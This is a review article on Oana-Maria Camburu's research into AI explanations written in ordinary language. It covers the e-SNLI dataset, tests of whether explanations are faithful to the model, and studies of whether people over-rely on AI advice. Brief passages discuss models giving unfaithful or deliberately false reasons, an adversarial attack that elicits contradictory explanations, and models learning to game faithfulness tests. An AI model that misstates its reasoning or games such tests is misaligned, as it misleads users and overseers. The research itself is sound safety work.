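# Oana-Maria Camburu on natural language explanations, AI safety and trust

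## The original case for explanations in ordinary language

Oana-Maria Camburu is a computer scientist who studies whether AI systems can explain their decisions in ordinary language, and how far people should trust those explanations. Camburu earned a doctorate at Oxford, stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher and then held a Leverhulme fellowship at University College London, according to the biography in King's College London NLP's *Thoughts You Can Trust?* (2025). Imperial College London's *People* page now lists Camburu as an assistant professor in computing.

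Most of the systems in question are neural networks, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A neural network normally outputs an answer without a reason. A natural language explanation is a free-text reason that a model gives for its own answer. In *Natural-XAI*, a tutorial at the ICML machine learning conference in July 2021, Camburu and Akata used the example of a self-driving car. The car stops, the passenger asks why, and the software answers that a person is crossing.

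That answer is plausible if the passenger finds it convincing. It is correct if it gives a valid reason for the right action, which it does if somebody is on the crossing, since cars should stop for people. It is faithful if it accurately reflects what led the software to brake. Suppose the network had learned to brake at painted stripes, and a pedestrian happened to be walking over them. The answer would be plausible and correct but unfaithful, and the passenger would wrongly conclude that the car also stops for people where there are no stripes. If the network had instead mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian, the same answer would be faithful but incorrect. That would be much more useful, because the passenger could look out of the window and see the mistake.

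In her Oxford thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) defined faithfulness and correctness separately and warned readers not to confuse them. The vocabulary was looser elsewhere; for example, one slide of the 2021 tutorial equates plausibility with correctness.

### The argument, 2018 to 2021

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, made the first version of the case, and the thesis and the tutorial filled it out. In outline:

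1. A model can be very accurate on test data and still rely on spurious correlations (patterns that predict the answer without being a reason for it) or on prejudice in its training data.
2. Neither the accuracy figure nor the inner workings of a deep network will show a user that this is happening.
3. The usual remedy, a display of the parts of the input that mattered most, is easy to misread and leaves out how those parts connect.
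4. Sentences in ordinary language are readable, can supply background knowledge and allow follow-up questions.
5. So models should give their reasons in ordinary language, and people should use those reasons to decide how far to rely on the model.

The thesis's main example for its opening premise comes from medicine. Neural networks beat traditional methods by a wide margin at predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. But in the training data, patients with a history of asthma died less often, because hospitals knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and so treated them faster and watched them more closely. A model that relied on this pattern would rate some of the most endangered patients as low risk. Test accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the test patients were treated in the same hospitals and their data has the same pattern.

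Camburu makes the same point in the thesis with less dramatic cases. One text classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy, partly by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". On prejudice, she cited gender stereotypes in the numerical word representations that language systems use, and doubts about the fairness of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend.

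A deep network is a long chain of mathematical functions. Camburu noted that one could print the whole chain as an "explanation" of any answer, but it would be useless. Researchers had therefore built tools that score or highlight the input words or image regions that mattered most. Camburu and colleagues objected that highlighted words leave out the relation between them. If a tool highlights "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors", the reader cannot tell whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman.

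The thesis adds a deeper difficulty, which is that different tools can explain the same score differently. Its example is a toy model that scores film reviews. The model returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. A review that contains both "good" and "nice" but not "very good" therefore scores 0.7. One family of tools looks for the smallest set of words sufficient for the score, and reports "nice" alone. Another family averages what each word adds across all combinations of words, and gives "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3. Both reports are accurate on their own terms, but a user who does not know what the tool measures will misread one of them, even for a model of four lines.

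People do misread these displays. Camburu and Akata cited a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, who surveyed 197 data scientists and found that few could accurately describe what the displays showed. This is good evidence against the displays, but not yet evidence that sentences do better. The tutorial slide includes a note that the study needs replicating with natural language explanations.

The positive case for sentences therefore rested mostly on what language can do. An end user can read them without training. They can also bring in facts that are not in the input. In Camburu's 2022 slides, *Neural Networks with Natural Language Explanations*, a car justifies speeding up partly by the 80 km/h limit on the road. Sentences also suit conversation. In the tutorial's illustration, the passenger then asks whether the car would have stopped for an empty crossing. The car replies that it would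 not, because there is no traffic light, but that it would have slowed down. Such an answer is useful because someone can check it by driving the car up to an empty crossing. However, the exchange illustrated what the authors hoped for and did not come from a working system.

Another argument was that people can write reasons in plain language without first learning a formal notation, so researchers can collect them in bulk and might one day mine them from existing text. A model could then learn from the reasons as well as the right answers, as people do.

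What would all this be for? The thesis gives four uses:

- People who are subject to a decision, such as patients and clients, get a justification, which the law in some countries requires.
- Doctors, judges and others who work with a system learn its strengths and limits.
- Researchers extract knowledge from patterns that a network has found in datasets too large for people to search.
- Developers diagnose faults and repair them.

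Camburu wrote that explanations should help doctors and judges "appropriately trust" a system's predictions. She was asking for calibrated trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, so an explanation may also lower trust. Much depends on whether explanations are faithful to how the system reached its predictions. An unfaithful explanation could lead a developer to fix a fault that the system doesn't have, or a scientist to learn a pattern that the network never used.

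So the conclusion also requires that the reasons a model gives are the reasons it acted on, or at least good evidence about them. This premise isn't in the list above, and in 2018 its support came from one dataset and a handful of experiments.

### The e-SNLI dataset

Camburu and colleagues needed many human explanations to train on, but few existed. They started from the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset, which has about 570,000 pairs of sentences. The task is to judge whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. If a man is leaning over a pickup truck, he must be touching a truck, so the label is "entailment". An adult holding a stick cannot be walking away empty-handed, so that pair is labeled "contradiction". A woman standing behind a child on a swing may or may not be a mother with her daughter, so the label is "neutral". The team added a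 human explanation to each pair. The explanation for the swing example is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

The explanations came from 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each wrote 86 on average, according to the thesis (the 2018 paper gives 860, which would mean more than five million explanations in total). Workers saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. The web page rejected explanations that were shorter than three words or copied either sentence. It also required some words that the worker had not highlighted, so that explanations would link the key words rather than just list them. For neutral pairs, workers could highlight words only in the hypothesis, because they tended to reverse the direction of the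 inference.

Many workers still saved effort by using templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The team searched for these templates and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that matched. They then graded a random sample of 1,000 by hand, giving partial credit where a worker gave only some of the necessary reasons. The error rate was 9.62% overall and highest for entailment, at 19.55%, where a full explanation often needs several reasons and workers stopped after one.

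### The hypothesis-only experiment

SNLI was a good choice for a study of bad reasoning because the dataset is known for spurious correlations. The people who wrote its hypotheses fell into habits, so "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "animal" and "outdoors" mostly in entailments. Earlier in 2018, Gururangan and colleagues had shown that a model given only the hypothesis could still get 67% of the labels right without doing the task, which is to judge how the hypothesis relates to a premise.

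Camburu and colleagues tested whether the same shortcut would produce correct explanations. They trained one network to predict the label from the hypothesis alone and another, with the same design for reading the sentence, to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test items, the first network got 66 labels right, while the second scored 6.83 out of 100 for its explanations. They concluded that it is much harder ("approx. 10x for this architecture") to rely on spurious correlations for correct explanations than for correct labels.

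Most of the optimism of these years was based on that ratio. If shortcuts produce correct answers but not correct reasons, then a model that produces correct reasons is probably not using shortcuts. The thesis explicitly presented the result as evidence that models with correct explanations are more reliable than models with only correct labels. The 2021 tutorial later gave the figure as an order of magnitude "for models", without restricting it to one architecture.

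I̶t̶ is weaker support than it looks.

 

The two scores have very different baselines, because a guess among three labels is right about a third of the time and a guess at a free-text explanation is almost never right. The network also lacked the premise, and many correct explanations have to mention something in it, so part of the failure was due to missing information. Weakness at writing explanations also contributed, since a similar network that saw both sentences scored only about 28 out of 100 when mislabelled items counted as zero. The experiment does not cover the case that matters most in practice, in which a model has both sentences, takes its label from a shortcut, and uses the premise only to write a good explanation afterwards.

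### Predicting first and explaining first

The same paper compared two ways of building a model that both answers and explains. In one, predict-then-explain, the network turns each sentence into a list of numbers and combines the lists, and a classifier uses the result to pick the label. A second component then uses the combined numbers and the label to write an explanation for that label. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors, α × (label error) + (1 − α) × (explanation error), and α = 0.6 gave the most accurate labels.

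In explain-then-predict, one network reads the two sentences and writes an explanation without seeing the label. A separate network then predicts the label from the explanation alone. This works on e-SNLI because the human explanations nearly always reveal the label. A network given only those explanations got 96.83% of the labels right. The team built a simple version and one with attention, which lets the network weigh particular words of the input as it writes.

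| Set-up | Labels right, full test set | Explanations correct, where the label was right (first 100 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no explanations | 84.01% | – |
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict, simple | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explain-then-predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Generating explanations after the label barely reduced accuracy, but about two thirds of the explanations were wrong. Generating the explanation first lowered accuracy by a little over two points and, in the better version, nearly doubled the share of correct explanations. Camburu and colleagues inferred that explaining first gives "a better trust" that when a model predicts the right label, it does so "for the right reasons".

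The explanation scores come from the first 100 test items, about 80 of which were labelled correctly, so each percentage could be off by ten points or so. A gap of 30 points is too large for that error to explain, but its cause is less clear. The team chose the predict-first model for its label accuracy and the explain-first models for the quality of their text, and gave an attention mechanism only to an explain-first model. About half of the improvement appeared when attention was added, and there was no predict-first model with attention to compare.

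The step from correct explanations to right reasons is the bigger problem. Explaining first does have a structural advantage, since the label can depend on the two sentences only through the explanation. But even in the best version, explanations for correctly labelled items lost more than a third of the available marks. The labelling network received only the explanation, so it was producing right labels from faulty explanations. It probably did this by relying on their wording. "X implies Y" signals entailment and "cannot be X and Y at the same time" signals contradiction, whatever X and Y are. One of the models in the paper correctly labelled a pair as a contradiction while explaining that a person cannot look at "a medical and a book at the same time". The explanation is nonsense, but its form is enough to indicate the label. Camburu and Akata later made the same objection, noting that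 the form of an explanation can be enough to predict the label, which probably undermines faithfulness.

The design also doesn't show how the first network produced its explanation. It could pick the template from a telltale word in the hypothesis and fill in the blanks.

Camburu described these experiments more cautiously in the thesis two years later. She noted that in predict-then-explain the explaining component has no access to the classifier's inner workings, and she recommended explaining first "to increase the probability" of faithful explanations. She replaced the sentence about trust and right reasons with one saying that explaining first yields more correct explanations but slightly lower accuracy. She left to further research whether the explanations gave reliable clues to the model's decisions. Later tests on much larger language models have not shown that explaining first reliably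 produces more faithful explanations.

The correctness of explanations is hard to interpret on its own, as results on unfamiliar data show. Camburu and colleagues ran the predict-first model, without further training, on MultiNLI, a dataset with a wider range of written and spoken English. It got 57.16% of the labels right, against 57.00% for the model that had never trained on explanations, which gave little support to the hope that such training would make models more robust on new data. Where the label was right, only 1.92% of the explanations were correct, and most were off-topic or meaningless. The model may have been guessing labels from shallow cues, in which case the poor explanations accurately reflected its lack of understanding. Or it may have had some grasp of the new sentences, and only the component that writes explanations failed. The explanations cannot show which of these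 happened. Training on explanations did modestly improve the network's general-purpose sentence representations, with significant gains on four of ten outside tasks and a loss on one.

### Plausibility and trust in the 2021 tutorial

By 2021, Camburu had an argument for trusting models that explain themselves well and several reasons to doubt it, and the tutorial contains both. In the slides on trust from *Part One* (2021), the half she presented alone, she writes that plausibility is not faithfulness, and that unfaithful explanations can lead people to trust a system too much or too little. She also writes that for models that generate their own explanations, plausibility "may fairly lead to higher trustworthiness", and cites the e-SNLI paper in support. A later slide includes the caveat that a model may learn to produce correct explanations regardless of how it reaches its answers.

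These claims are compatible if one reads the favourable one as a claim about evidence. Good reasons can raise the odds that a model is sound without proving it, just as a student's clear working raises a teacher's confidence in the answer. How much they should raise the odds depends on how hard it is to produce good reasons without using them to reach the answer. This was hard for the networks of 2018, which had one-layer text generators and a vocabulary of about 12,000 words, and struggled to explain even what they got right. Modern language models easily write valid explanations of such sentence pairs. The better a model writes, the less a well-written reason reveals about how it reached the answer, and the tenfold gap offers no protection when models can easily write good reasons.

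The warning about unfaithfulness does not weaken in the same way. The thesis had already called unfaithful explanations dangerous because they can lead people to trust hazardous models or reject reliable ones, and fluency makes misplaced trust more likely. Camburu nevertheless continued to put correctness first for some time. According to the abstract of a talk, the University of Edinburgh's *Can AI Models Give Us Correct, Faithful, and Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (2023), explanations should first be correct, because a model that seems right for the wrong reasons is of little use, and second be faithful, because a model that is "lying" to its users may dangerously influence their decisions.

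## Testing whether explanations are true of the model

Camburu had already warned about unfaithful explanations in her thesis, where she also noted that a network that explains itself may suffer from the same biases that made people want an explanation in the first place. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether a convincing explanation is true of the model, and one that is untrue gives them a reason to stop checking, whereas a bad explanation at least alerts them to a problem.

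In slides for a 2023 talk at Imperial College London, Camburu wrote that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable but that some faithfulness is necessary. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers need a way to measure it. She began trying to check explanations in 2019, a year after e-SNLI, so her later emphasis on faithfulness grew out of her early work.

Explanations are hard to check because nobody knows the real reasons behind a network's answer, so the tests below all rely on indirect signs.

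### Explanations that contradict each other

In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for pairs of explanations that cannot both be right. For example, a model might answer that there is an animal in a picture "because there is a dog", but that there is no Husky in the same picture "because there is no dog".

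The team attacked the explain-then-predict model with attention, which had produced the most correct explanations in the e-SNLI experiments. The attack works as follows:

1. Train a second network to do the task backwards. Given a premise and an explanation, it writes a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
2. Take an explanation that the original model gave for a test item and write contradictory versions of it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into the template for another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep."
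3. Give each contradictory version to the backward network, along with the original premise, to get a new hypothesis.
4. Give the original model the premise and the new hypothesis, and check whether it writes one of the contradictory sentences word for word.

One premise described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

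Starting from 9,824 test items, the attack found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. The team read 100 of these and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which gives an estimate of about 443 distinct realistic pairs, or 4.51% of the test items. The true number is probably higher, because the attack counted only exact matches and never varied the premise. But users would meet contradictions much less often, because the attack searched for them deliberately. The researchers found none when they read 50 of the model's explanations and then 20 more that all mentioned a woman. The model also coped well with some pairs designed to confuse it, writing "Not all birds are a swan" in one direction and "A swan is a bird" in the other.

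When two explanations contradict each other, either at least one misdescribes how the model decided or at least one decision was itself faulty, and the contradiction alone doesn't show which. In the Husky example, the model might have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would be in the model's vision. In the snowboarding example, the second label is wrong, so that decision was faulty whether or not the explanation describes it accurately. Camburu and colleagues did not try to sort their contradictory pairs by type of fault. Passing the test would also be weak evidence that a model's explanations are faithful, since the model could give the same false reason every time.

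*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023, with Camburu as last author) strengthened the attack and tried it on better models. The models that wrote more correct explanations did not necessarily contradict themselves less. This casts doubt on the 2018 argument, which treated correct explanations as a sign that the model was sound.

### Changing the input

A more direct approach is to change the input and check whether the explanation changes accordingly. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues proposed two such tests in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023).

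Their counterfactual test inserts a word or short phrase into the input. If this changes the model's answer, the new explanation should mention the inserted text. In one item, the premise describes a musician in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable since the suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the word "blue".

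The researchers looked for such words by inserting random adjectives and adverbs and by training a second network to propose insertions. Each method tried four candidates at each of four positions in an item. They tested versions of T5-base, a small language model by current standards, trained on e-SNLI and on two datasets of common-sense problems. When an insertion changed the answer, the explanation omitted the inserted word in 41% to 60% of cases on e-SNLI, depending on the model and the search method, and in 67% to 88% on the other two datasets. With both methods combined, the researchers found at least one such omission for 31% to 59% of all test items.

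These figures don't measure how often explanations are unfaithful. A longer search would find more failures, and an explanation can leave out one reason and still report others accurately. The insertion might also work indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues thought this would be rare but did not test it. They did check 800 cases for explanations that paraphrased the inserted word, and found none.

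The input reconstruction test builds a new input from the reasons stated in an explanation. If those reasons were enough for the original answer, the model should give the same answer to the new input. One model judged a pair of sentences neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned this into a new pair, with "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis. This time the model answered "entailment" and explained that the two sentences meant the same thing.

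This method depends on explanations that follow a template, so it could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI items. The answer changed in roughly a fifth of those. On ComVE, where the task is to pick which of two sentences violates common sense, every item could be rebuilt, and the failure rate was between 23% and 40%. Some failures may have occurred because a rebuilt input lacks the detail of the original and may be unusual input for the model.

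Both tests are relevant to the 2018 inference that explaining first makes a model more likely to be right for the right reasons. Atanasova and colleagues compared explain-first models with models that write an explanation for a particular label, and reported no consistent ranking. If one averages their results over datasets and designs, the combined counterfactual search found unfaithful explanations on 46.2% of items for the explain-first group and 43.9% for the label-first group. On input reconstruction the order was reversed, at 19.3% and 21.5%.

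I would not call this a refutation of the 2018 design, in which the labelling network saw only the explanation.

In the 2023 version, that network also received the original sentences, so it could answer without using the explanation. But language models that reason before they answer also have the question as input when they answer, so the 2023 set-up is closer to how people use explanations now.

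### Mentioning everything

A model that copied out its entire input as an "explanation" would get a perfect score on the counterfactual test, because it would always mention the inserted word. Its explanations would not tell the reader which words mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024), which Camburu co-wrote, describes this flaw and a second one. The test registers an effect only when the model's top answer changes. A word that moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% can therefore count as influential, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

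Their replacement, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), deals with both problems. It measures an inserted word's influence by the shift in the model's probabilities, calculated as half the sum of the absolute changes across all possible answers. In one item, four horses pull a carriage and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" cut the probability of "neutral" from 75% to 5% and raised "contradiction" from 24% to 94%, a shift of about 0.7. The explanation, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", is illogical, but it does reveal what changed the model's prediction. The CCT is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. A score of 0 means mentions carry no information about influence, and 1 is the maximum.

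Siegel and colleagues ran both tests on three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. The results for the largest, with 70 billion parameters, were:

| Dataset | Influential words omitted, predict first | Influential words omitted, explain first | CCT, predict first | CCT, explain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 37.2% | 0.411 | 0.304 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 28.8% | 0.083 | 0.038 |
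| ComVE | 70.0% | 69.2% | 0.172 | 0.238 |

The ECQA explanations look the most faithful of all by the 2023 measure, since they omit the fewest influential words, but they are close to useless by the CCT. The model was imitating the human explanations in that dataset, which go through every option in turn, so it repeated most of the question whatever the question contained. When the researchers added the word "elaborate" to a question about where one would find fish for sale, the word had almost no effect on the answer, but the explanation mentioned elaborate fish for every option.

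The order of explanation and answer again made no consistent difference. Predicting first scored higher on e-SNLI at all three model sizes, and explaining first scored higher on ComVE at all three. Siegel and colleagues' distinction between causal and explanatory faithfulness helps to explain why. An explanation is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, which is possible only when the explanation is written first. It is explanatorily faithful if it describes what led to the answer, even if it is written afterwards. Explaining first was a way to secure causal faithfulness, but these tests measure explanatory faithfulness, which users need in order to know what the model relied on.

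### Phi-CCT

The CCT needs the model's probabilities, which companies do not always disclose. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, again including Camburu, 2025) therefore introduces a simpler version, Phi-CCT. It records only whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, then correlates the two.

Suppose that researchers make 100 insertions, of which 50 change the answer and 50 do not. The explanations mention 30 of the 50 influential words and 10 of the 50 others. Then

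phi = (30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) ≈ 0.41

The numerator compares the cases the explanation got right (30 influential words mentioned, 40 others left out) with the cases it got wrong (20 influential words left out, 10 others mentioned). The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. A wordier model that mentioned 30 of the influential words and 30 of the others would have a phi of 0, because it would mention both kinds of word equally often. The 2023 test would give both models the same score, since each omits 20 of the 50 influential words.

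Across the study's experiments, Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the full CCT, while the 2023 test accounted for only 9%. Researchers have still kept using the 2023 test. For example, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used it to compare ways of getting models to improve their own explanations. A method could appear to improve faithfulness on that test just by making explanations longer.

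Phi-CCT has its own weakness, because it depends on how often insertions change the answer. If only 10 of 1,010 insertions are influential, the first model above still mentions 60% of influential words and 20% of the others, but its phi falls from 0.41 to about 0.10 because its 200 unnecessary mentions far outnumber its 6 useful ones. Influential insertions can be this rare in practice. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. As a result, both correlation scores favour short explanations.

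To solve this, Siegel and colleagues asked each model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they plotted the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned. They called the area under the resulting curve F-AUROC. It runs from 0.5, for explanations that carry no information about influence, to 1. The model in the example would score 0.7 from its single point, regardless of how rare influential insertions were.

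### Larger models do better

The 2025 study tested 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, with 20,000 insertions in each of three datasets. Within each family, larger models were more faithful, and every measure of faithfulness rose with accuracy on the task. F-AUROC correlated most closely with accuracy.

Of the 75 models, 41 were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow users' requests. The tuning made it possible to control the length of their explanations. Longer explanations mentioned more of the influential words but also more of the irrelevant ones, and instruction-tuning did not clearly improve that trade-off.

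The trend with size is good news for Camburu's original programme, and it goes against the fear that models that write better would just be better at making up reasons. But large models still fail in ways that a reader would not notice. In one item, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B answered "neutral", with the explanation that he might be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the probability of "entailment" rose from 0.2% to 93.8%. The new explanation was that the man was sweeping the ground, "which implies he is outdoors". This is plausible and supports the label in the dataset, but nobody reading it would guess that adding the word "greyish" had changed the answer.

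Siegel and colleagues were also cautious about what the trend means for safety. Their tasks were ordinary common-sense problems, where an accurate model's real reasons are usually ones that people would accept, so a model has little to gain by giving others. Overseers mostly care about cases where the real reason is prejudice or deception. If models' explanations are less faithful in those cases, tests on ordinary tasks will overstate how faithful they are. Siegel and colleagues also warned that a model trained to score well on the test could learn tricks, such as mentioning only adjectives and adverbs, the only words the test inserts.

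### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

A more basic objection is that none of these tests looks inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argued in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that existing tests compare a model's outputs with each other, and so measure only whether the model is consistent with itself. A faithful explanation has to match the process that produced the answer, which is usually unknown. In their view, a test that looked inside the model would be more like a lie detector, using signals that the model cannot easily suppress.

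Siegel and colleagues replied that changing the input does reveal something about the model's reasoning process. If adding a word changes the model's probabilities, its reasoning depends on that word in that context, so it is fair to ask whether the explanation reflects this. They also doubted that examining a model's internals is automatically more reliable. One well-known method used internal activity to detect when an answer contradicted the model's own knowledge, but later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

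The reply seems right but incomplete. Contradictory explanations are only a sign of inconsistency, but inserting a word is a controlled experiment on the model, and its result is a fact about the model regardless of the explanation. The experiment doesn't show how the word had its effect, though. In the musician example, "blue" might have changed the answer because it conflicts with "black", or because the model had learned to associate colour words with contradictions. An explanation that mentioned "blue" would pass in both cases, even if it gave the wrong reason for the word's effect. The automatic check looks only for the word, so a nonsensical sentence containing it would also pass.

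So a failed test is more informative than a passed one. If a word reliably changes the model's answer but the explanations leave it out, a user who relies on them will be wrong about what affects the answer. If the explanations mention the word, the user knows one thing that mattered but may still be wrong about why it mattered.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a 2026 paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who include Siegel but not Camburu, argued that tests that bias a model's decision do not scale to the strongest current models, because the bias too often has no effect. They instead measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Across 18 leading models, explanations consistently helped, although they remained imperfect. This measure does not require finding an influential word, and it is closer to what users want from an explanation,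 which is to know what the system will do next.

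## Whether explanations help people judge when an AI is wrong

If explanations support calibrated trust, as Camburu first argued, people who see them should accept more of an AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. If fluent text is persuasive whatever its merits, as she later warned, they should accept more of both. Researchers call accepting wrong answers over-reliance, and measuring it requires experiments on people as well as on models.

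### The chest X-ray study

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), with Camburu as senior author, reports such an experiment with 85 doctors and medical students. The participants had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, so they knew enough to question an AI's advice and could still benefit from it.

Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, either alone, with a written explanation, with a saliency map (a heat map of the image regions that mattered most to the model), or with both. Participants then judged whether the finding was "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". They worked through the conditions in random order, and the most accurate fifth earned double pay. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different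 AI, but one image classifier made all the suggestions, and 70% were right in every condition.

Three radiologists decided which suggestions were right and rated, from 1 to 7, how much of each explanation was clinically correct. When a suggestion was wrong, they rated how well the explanation picked out features of the image that would be relevant to the suggested finding, so a wrong suggestion could still have a highly rated explanation.

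Over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they were more accurate with text alone, by 6.6 points compared with a map alone and 5.7 points compared with both. Both results are consistent with participants agreeing with the AI more often when they saw text alone (67.3% of the time, against an average of 63.8% for the other explanation types).

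Text explanations were most harmful when they were highly rated but the AI's suggestion was wrong. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the suggestion than when they saw no explanation. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and its highly rated explanations misled participants into agreeing. In another, it wrongly suggested a partial lung collapse, but its poor explanations helped participants spot the mistake.

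Combining text with a map worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the advice, meaning good explanations for right suggestions and bad ones for wrong suggestions. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. When quality and advice did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with maps alone and by 3.9 points with the combination, though the second drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the study's effects lost significance once the team corrected for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of the combination in matched cases remained significant.

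Maps may help because people can see when a map is bad. When participants rightly rejected the AI's advice, they rated less correct maps as more useful. Their ratings of text explanations showed no such pattern, probably because text can read smoothly even when it is wrong.

Kayser (2025) later wrote in *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* that clinicians' over-reliance on text led to more diagnostic errors. That is true of the cases where the AI was wrong, but not of the study as a whole, where extra correct acceptances roughly offset the extra mistakes. This balance depends on the AI's accuracy, because a tendency to agree with the AI causes more errors the more often the AI is wrong.

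The study lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether clinicians would learn to discount the text over months of use. Its explanations came from a specialised model trained on radiology reports, and general-purpose chatbots may affect readers differently.

### Correct explanations and faithful ones

Kayser and colleagues varied how correct the explanations were. They distinguished correctness from faithfulness, which they did not measure. Their results support the claim that convincing text leads people to accept wrong answers, but they did not test whether unfaithfulness itself does harm.

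To see why the difference matters, suppose technicians label X-rays taken at the bedside, where the sickest patients are scanned, and so an AI has learned to associate the label with pneumonia. It now wrongly suggests pneumonia for a bedside patient who has only a faint, harmless haze in one lung.

A faithful explanation would be "Pneumonia is likely because this is a bedside scan." The doctor knows that a bedside scan is not a sign of pneumonia, so she rejects the advice. She also learns to distrust the AI's pneumonia warnings for other patients scanned at the bedside.

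An unfaithful explanation might be "Haze at the base of the right lung suggests pneumonia." The doctor looks, sees the haze and agrees. Radiologists might well rate this explanation highly because the haze is real and relevant to pneumonia, but the explanation hides the reason for the error.

Suppose that a different AI really had relied on the haze. The same sentence would then be faithful. The doctor would probably still make the same mistake, but she would at least know that the system treats faint haze as pneumonia, and could watch for that. The misleading explanations in the X-ray study could have been faithful or unfaithful.

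Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing faithfulness in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, which compared explanations a language model wrote when asked for its reasoning with ones it wrote when told to lie about its reasoning. Readers who ranked responses against each other trusted the deliberately unfaithful ones less. According to a summary by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, readers who saw responses in isolation, as users normally do, rated both kinds as equally trustworthy. However, Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful, and they measured readers' reported trust, not whether readers accepted wrong answers.

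### Studies with language models

Three recent studies by other groups measured how often people accept a language model's right and wrong answers.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people hard factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

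Palod and colleagues gave 125 high-school graduates, 25 per condition, science and maths problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Most could not solve the problems themselves, so they had to rely on what they were shown. One group saw the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes before its answer), another saw a summary of the trace, a third saw a one-sided case for the answer, and a fourth saw arguments for and against it.

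In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people check factual claims with two evidence documents one click away. The AI's explanations either justified its verdict or described why it was uncertain. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

| Study | What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
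|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | One-sided case | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Warren and colleagues | Evidence only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| | Evidence and reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
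| | Evidence and reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Showing participants an explanation in favor of the answer raised their acceptance of wrong answers by about four points in every study. In the first two studies, it also raised their acceptance of right answers by 11 and 14 points, so they judged slightly more answers correctly overall. The increase for wrong answers is over-reliance, but the explanations weren't purely persuasive, because they raised acceptance of right answers more.

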